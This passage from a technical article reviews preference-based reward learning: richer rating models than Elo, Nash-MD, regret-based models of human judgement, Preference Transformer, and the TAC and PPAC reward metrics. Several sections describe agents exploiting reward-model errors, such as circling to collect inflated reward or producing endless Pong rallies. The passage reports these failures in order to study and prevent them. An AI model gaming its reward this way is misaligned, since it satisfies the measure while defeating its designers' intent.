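A more practical test is whether a richer model predicts results better. The table compares the single-number systems with two alternatives that can represent cycles. One gives each player two lists of four numbers, and the other keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players. Each score is the method's average preference loss when predicting the next result, so lower is better.

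| Collection | Games per player | Elo | Best of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill | Lists of numbers | Separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
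| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

A single-number system was best in every game except Hearthstone. But plain Elo was clearly worse in Go than the systems that use lists of numbers, and very slightly worse in chess.

The explanation splits the average loss into two parts:

$$\text{average loss} = \text{loss of the best fixed ratings} + \text{average regret}.$$

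The first part measures how badly the model fits with the best ratings that could be chosen after seeing all the results. The *regret* is the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. A richer model lowers the first part but has more numbers to learn, which raises the regret. The bound described earlier on Elo's excess loss is a bound on its regret. The lists of numbers have no such guarantee, because their loss is not convex.

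In simulations with 100,000 games, Elo predicted well with 1,000 players, but the richer methods could predict better with only 100. On the real data, regret typically dominated until there were about 1,000 times as many games as players. The votes on language models far exceed that ratio, but the richer model hardly fits them better.

Robot clips that judges compare only once or twice are at the opposite extreme. These experiments did not test a neural network that shares its parameters across clips.

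### Ratings with more than one number

The lists of numbers in that test are a form of *mElo*, a multidimensional version of Elo. In the simplest case, each item has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the log-odds that A beats B are

$$u_A v_B - u_B v_A.$$

If $v$ is 1 for every item, the formula reduces to $u_A - u_B$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Other values can represent a cycle. For example, A at $(1.265,\ 0)$, B at $(-0.632,\ 1.095)$ and C at $(-0.632,\ -1.095)$ are evenly spaced points on a circle. The formula gives log-odds of 1.386 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so it reproduces the 80% cycle exactly. With longer lists, the model adds up several such terms.

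The update is again a gradient step. After a comparison of A with B, $u_A$ moves by the step size times the surprise times $v_B$, and the other three numbers move by similar rules. The numbers have to start at small random values, because if they were all zero, every update would be zero.

A *general preference model* goes further and drops scores for single clips. A network takes both clips as input and returns the probability that a judge prefers the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true share of judges who prefer the first clip in every pair it has seen, however often each pair appears. This removes the dependence on the choice of pairs, but with limited data the network will still be less accurate on rare ones.

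A reward model scores 1,000 answers in 1,000 steps, but comparing every pair takes 499,500. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this quadratic growth in computation prohibitive and instead splits preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part.

### A policy that no other policy beats

An agent can't simply maximise a general preference model, because the model scores a clip only relative to another clip. Munos and colleagues solve this by treating training as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers the behaviour of $\pi$ to that of $\pi'$. The goal is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

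$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This policy is a *Nash equilibrium* of the game. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage, and $\pi^*$ therefore wins at least half the time against any other policy. Such a policy always exists if policies can choose at random. In the 80% cycle, $\pi^*$ picks A, B and C a third of the time each, and every clip wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture.

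Randomising between answers can represent a divided group of judges better than maximising a reward does. In one of the paper's examples, each judge has a strong opinion about only one pair of answers. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of judges, a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives answer 1. If the first group becomes slightly larger than each of the others, the policy always gives answer 2. The equilibrium changes smoothly with the group sizes. With the original sizes, it gives answer 1 35% of the time, answer 2 35% of the time and answer 3 30% of the time.

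The equilibrium can differ from the highest-rated policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues show this with three actions whose ratings are 0, $\ln 9 = 2.20$ and $\ln 2 = 0.69$. A policy that can choose freely does best to always take the second action, by either standard. But suppose a policy must choose the first action twice as often as the second. For the robot, the actions could be falling, running and shuffling, where an attempt to run ends in a fall two times out of three.

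| | Average rating | Chance of winning against the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Try to run (two thirds falls, one third runs) | 0.73 | 49.5% |
| Always shuffle | 0.69 | 50.5% |

The shuffle beats a fall two times in three and a run two times in eleven, so on average it beats trying to run 50 times in 99. But trying to run has the higher average rating, because a run is rated much higher than a shuffle. The win rate measures only how often one policy is better, not by how much. Which policy the robot should choose depends on whether a large rating difference means a large difference in value or only that judges agree.

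If an agent always trains against its latest self, it can keep cycling from A to C to B and back to A instead of reaching the equilibrium. The paper's algorithm, *Nash-MD*, instead trains against a blend of the current policy and the original one, and penalises departures from the original. Munos and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

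The researchers tried the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the final judge. The best version won 60% of the time against a model trained on an ordinary reward. A version trained only against its latest self won 49% of the time, and one trained only against the original model won 15%. The researchers say they did not mean the experiment to show that one approach is superior, since the two rely on separate learned models that may differ in quality.

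Walking is harder to learn than summarising because the judges compare sequences of many actions. Wang, Liu and Jin show that an unbeaten policy exists even when judges have arbitrary preferences between whole trajectories. If the judges care only about the final state, each player can separately run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent controls. If they care about the whole trajectory, the players need a more complicated method.

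### The case for a single reward

The main argument for keeping one number per clip is that it greatly simplifies the agent's task. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that when judgements come from a reward, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can use them with few or no extra practice runs. General preferences turn the same task into a two-player game.

The known cycles also tend to do little harm. GPT-4-Turbo produced most of them among answers of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one matters little. Many come from the order in which the judge sees the answers, an effect a designer would rather average out than reproduce. A model that can represent every cycle can also learn cycles that are only noise, especially when comparisons are few.

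*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) takes this view. It describes human preferences as often intransitive, but uses a Bradley-Terry reward as a smooth approximation. It looks for groups of similar examples with inconsistent labels, then corrects or down-weights labels that both create cycles and contradict a reward model checked against human-verified data. *ELSPR* (2025) similarly proposes removing circular preferences from the data used to train AI judges. This works well if the cycles are mistakes. But if they come from groups of people who want different things, cleaning the data hides the disagreement and favours whichever group's labels match the checker's.

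A designer who keeps a single reward can find out how much it distorts the judgements by having judges compare all three pairs in some sets of three clips, including the pair whose result seems obvious. If the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C nearly sum to the log-odds of A beating C, the choice of pairs hardly affects the scores. If they don't, spreading the comparisons evenly over the pairs keeps the scores from depending on which pairs happened to be chosen. Measuring log-odds precisely takes many judgements. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, their measure of intransitivity needed more than 1,000 games per pair to settle fully, although a strong cycle showed up much earlier.

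## Does a reward that predicts judgements produce the intended behaviour?

Training adjusts a reward model so that the clips judges preferred have a higher total reward than the clips they rejected. The agent then uses the model to choose individual actions, and its choices often lead to situations that no judge has seen. A model can therefore predict most judgements correctly and still train a robot that walks badly. People may not judge clips by adding up rewards, the model may get a clip's total right but assign the reward to the wrong steps, or the agent may find behaviour that the model overrates.

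### Do people add up rewards?

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and loses one point at every step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that a judge is equally likely to choose either. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer A. They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones.

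Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have certain results, a clip with return $R$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ has the regret

$$V^*(s_0) - \big[R + V^*(s_k)\big].$$

If the robot starts ten steps from the goal, $V^*(s_0)$ is −10. Clip A ends eight steps away, so its regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. Clip B ends twelve steps away, so its regret is 4. The regret model still applies the logistic curve, but to the difference in regret, so it predicts that the judge prefers A with probability $\sigma(4)$, or 98%.

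The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from the same paper, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, while in the other a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip because that car has not yet lost any points, whereas the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

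When results depend on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The *advantage* of a single action, $A^*(s,a)$, is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars. After removing workers who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The average preference loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave the workers' actual answers a typical probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model gave them 54%. The difference is real but small, and neither model predicts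 individual answers well.

The regret model also produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model when trained on roughly 20 to 90 judgements. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the summed-reward model's success depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than moving at random.

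The regret model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, which requires some idea of what will happen next. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this is a strong assumption and proposes a model between the regret and summed-reward models that considers how promising the end of a clip looks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts that regret describes people better but notes that the summed-reward model is still attractive because it is simpler to fit. With regret, the system must re-estimate the best achievable returns each time it updates the learned reward.

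### Why the wrong model often works

If people judge by regret and a system fits summed rewards to their answers, the "reward" it learns is an estimate of the advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that this does no harm if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state then earns zero and every other action earns a negative reward, so an agent that maximises its return takes the best action everywhere. Learning is easier than with the true reward, because the agent does not have to look ahead.

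A small error in the learned values can spoil this. If they are all 0.05 too high, a robot that walks in a circle earns 0.05 at every step, so it earns the most by never reaching the goal. As described earlier, comparisons of clips of equal length can't rule out a constant error like this. The 2023 paper therefore recommends skipping further reinforcement learning and choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state, a choice that a constant error doesn't affect.

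Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and learn the policy directly from the judgements. They use a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages, and the usual preference loss trains the policy. If $\alpha = 1$ and there is no discounting, the predicted probability that a judge prefers clip A is

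$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(A) + \pi(B)},$$

where $\pi(A)$ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to A's actions. For example, if it gives each of two actions in A a probability of 0.5 and each of two actions in B a probability of 0.4, the prediction is $0.25/(0.25+0.16)$, or 61%. There is no free constant, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to one. Direct preference optimisation, the method for language models, is the special case with one-step clips that start in the same state.

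The judgements still provide little information about actions that appear in no clip, and many policies fit them equally well. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the losing clip's score less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

The method was tested on six robot-arm tasks, with a script that judged clips by regret. When each clip appeared in one comparison, the method beat reinforcement learning on a learned reward in five of the six tasks. When the agents worked from images, the two performed about equally well, but the new method trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the other, and needed less than a quarter of the parameters.

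The results with human judgements were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used four sets of recordings of two simulated robots, with 100 or 500 judgements each, and first trained a separate model to label many more pairs. Their method scored higher than the learned reward on the first three sets (109 to 100, 109 to 89 and 72 to 60) but lower on the last (48 to 72). They suspect that the judge in the last set followed fixed rules that didn't match the regret model. So far, there is stronger evidence that regret describes how people judge than that using it trains better robots.

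### Which steps deserve the credit?

Suppose a judge's verdicts show that a five-step clip containing one trip is worth five points less than one with five ordinary steps. A reward function can divide that difference among the steps in several ways.

A learned per-step reward has to give the same value to an ordinary step wherever it occurs. Only the trip differs between the two clips, so its reward must be five points lower than an ordinary step's. Some other methods spread a trajectory's return equally over its steps, which would assign −1 to every step in the clip with the trip. If half the clips contain a trip, an ordinary step then averages −0.44 and a trip −1, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 0.56. ERRL, the Elo-based method, divides each *correction* equally instead of the return, so later corrections can still separate the trip from the steps around it.

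Even a per-step reward can't separate events that always occur together, as with the harmless twitch described earlier. If the robot staggers after every trip, the model may assign the five-point penalty to the stagger, and an agent could then raise its return by falling flat when it trips instead of staggering. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks judges to record the reasons for their judgements and trains the reward model to predict both.

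Shorter clips also make it easier to assign credit, because fewer steps could explain each judgement. But they make the summed-reward model less realistic. Regret and summed reward predict the same judgements for two complete attempts from the same starting state, provided that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. For short clips, their predictions can differ, as the example of the car near the wall shows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trajectories for this reason, though it notes that this makes assigning credit harder.

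Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let the importance of a step vary. Their network gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$ that can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and a weight $w_t$ that depends on the whole clip. The clip's score is

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

and the weights add up to one. In a maze task, the weights rose sharply at events such as the turn towards the goal or the moment when the robot flipped over.

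The researchers themselves judged 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per task, then trained agents on fixed recordings. The table shows scores averaged over eight runs.

| Reward model | Four-legged robot in a maze | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Remembers earlier steps, equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
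| (True reward) | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The gain in the maze is large, but the weights may not account for all of it, because the second and third models also use different types of network. Memory itself matters for some tasks. With 300 judgements, the method taught a Hopper robot to do two backflips in a single jump, while a model without memory failed. In this task, the value of a movement depends on how many turns the robot has already made.

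The agent receives only $\hat r_t$, without the weights, so it maximises the plain sum of rewards rather than the weighted score that the network fitted. Suppose a clip has three steps with a reward of 1 and a trip with a reward of −2, and the network gives the trip a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each. The clip's score is −1.1, so the network predicts that a judge would prefer a clip in which nothing happens, which scores 0. But the plain sum is +1, so the agent would choose the clip with the trip. The good results show that this conflict was not serious in these tasks, but the method does not rule it out.

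Kim and colleagues also found that people often disagreed with a script that judged by adding up the true rewards. In the maze, people considered which way the robot was heading, as the regret model predicts, but the script did not. Tests with scripted judges can therefore overstate how well a summed-reward model would work with people.

### An agent that looks for high rewards finds errors

Suppose many gaits are equally good, and the reward model's score for each one has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The model overrates the highest-scoring of ten gaits by 1.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 1,000 possibilities, so a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about the behaviour the agent settles on.

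Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how much performance can be lost when agents are trained on a learned reward instead of the true one. They trained reward models on fixed collections of human ratings converted into pairwise judgements, about 5,700 per person for the Hopper task. Hopper agents trained on rewards learned with the standard preference loss earned an average true return of 991, while those trained on the true reward earned 2,540. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, the corresponding returns were −30.6 and −3.5, where zero is best.

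The experiment did not separate exploited errors from other causes. The raters may have valued something that the true reward leaves out, and as few as 108 rated clips could supply 5,700 pairs, so the number of pairs overstates the information in them. Still, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the true reward on similar robots with only 700 judgements. They kept collecting judgements during training, which is an important difference. When they stopped, they got the endless Pong rallies.

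Fresh comparisons work because they show judges the behaviour that the reward model overrates. If the agent discovers a lurching gait that the model scores too highly, the next batch of clips will show that gait, and its score will fall. The agent may then find another error, so the process has to continue. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, point out that each round requires training a policy, running it and asking for more judgements, which can be too expensive or dangerous outside a cheap simulation. They instead have judges compare imagined outcomes, such as a long lockdown with few critical cases and a looser one with more. This avoids running bad policies, but no judge sees what the trained agent does.

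### Is the right order enough?

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the distances between scores as well as their order. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that some uses do not need the distances. Suppose a language model writes 500 answers and a reward model is used to select the best. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would give the same answer the highest score. For this use, the reward model needs only *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks answers as the true reward does.

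They therefore tried a simpler method, which labels every winning answer 1 and every losing answer 0, ignores which answers were paired, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. They compared this with the Bradley-Terry loss in more than 12,000 set-ups, using six language models, two datasets and a larger reward model as the judge. The classifiers generally picked better answers, and they lost less accuracy as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

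A classifier that predicts whether a clip wins without considering its opponent can rank behaviours wrongly, as Muslimani and colleagues note. Suppose a walking robot's early clips show falls and shuffles, its later clips show walks and runs, and the judge compares only clips from the same period. Shuffles mostly beat falls and walks mostly lose to runs, so the classifier ranks shuffling above walking. A Bradley-Terry fit with a separate score for each gait doesn't determine the order of shuffling and walking until someone compares gaits from the two periods. Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in language, where comparing answers to different questions improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each question were of similar quality.

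Ranking single steps correctly is also not enough when an agent adds up rewards. Suppose a steady walk earns 2 points on each of three steps, while a lunge earns 5 on the first step and nothing on the next two. The walk is better, by 6 points to 5. Squaring the rewards keeps the single steps in the same order, but the lunge then totals 25 points and the walk only 12.

Chance causes the same problem, as it did for the robot choosing between running and shuffling. Knox and colleagues show that judging by regret would avoid it. In their example, a gamble loses 10 points half the time and wins the other half, and the alternative is a safe action worth 0. The agent should gamble if a win is worth 11 points, but not if it is worth 9. A judge who compares outcomes without error ranks a win above the safe action and a loss below it in both cases. A judge who compares decisions by their regret would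 prefer the gamble when a win is worth 11 and the safe action when it is worth 9. Sun and colleagues' argument holds for picking one answer from a list, but a walking robot needs the distances between rewards as well as their order.

### Measuring a reward before using it

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) measures how well a reward function reproduces a set of judgements. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that the reward puts in the judge's order and $Q$ the number that it reverses. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

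$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A reward that agrees with 90% of the judgements scores 0.8.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to adjust the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see which trajectories their reward function scored higher, and six also saw the TAC score. Agents trained on those six practitioners' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's. The groups were small and the results varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant.

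The researchers then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score, *Soft-TAC*. For a pair whose winner is ahead by $x$ points, the loss is

$$1 - \tanh(\alpha x) = 2\,\big[1 - \sigma(2\alpha x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is twice the probability that a Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards would give to the opposite of the judge's verdict. Minimising it maximises the average probability of the verdicts, the objective that Lambert warned about, so the size of the rewards no longer reflects how often the judge prefers one clip to the other. But single mistakes have little effect. With $\alpha = 1$, when the judge prefers a clip whose reward is 3 lower, the gradient with respect to the reward difference has magnitude 0.01, compared with 0.95 under the usual loss.

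Soft-TAC did about as well as the usual loss or better. The Hopper's return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with the usual loss, a negligible difference. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers learned one weight, the reward for progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. The weight was 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with the usual loss, and the resulting agents averaged laps of 271 and 278 seconds. Learning with the usual loss had stalled because the gradients from a few comparisons that the model couldn't fit cancelled those from the rest.

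A high TAC score does not guarantee a good reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test, the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. They assume that the preferred trajectories come from an expert and the rejected ones from a weaker policy, and use these trajectories to build a series of policies that improve step by step from the weaker one to the expert. They then run each policy and rank the policies by the total reward that the candidate reward function assigns. PPAC is the correlation between this ranking and the policies' order in the series. The table shows the results for a maze with a locked door and a simulated Cheetah.

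| Reward function tested | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, maze | PPAC, Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC gave a perfect score to rewards that would teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Every pair in the test compared an expert trajectory with a mediocre one, and even a distorted reward can rank those correctly. Pairs of trajectories with similar quality would have exposed more of the errors. PPAC creates such intermediate cases, but it depends on the preferred trajectories being close to optimal, which is rarely true early in a robot's training.

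Both measures also score a reward on behaviour that exists before any agent has trained on it, so they can miss errors that an agent would learn to exploit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, computed TAC on 500 trajectories from agents that were learning from the true reward and so had no reason to exploit errors in the learned one. Wang, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that a high PPAC score is evidence for a reward only within the range of the trajectories supplied. Testing a reward beyond that range requires training an agent on it and judging the result. Kim and colleagues did this when they compared trajectories from their maze agents without knowing which reward had produced which. This method needs a training run for every candidate reward, and if the agent does badly, the cause may be the training instead of the reward.
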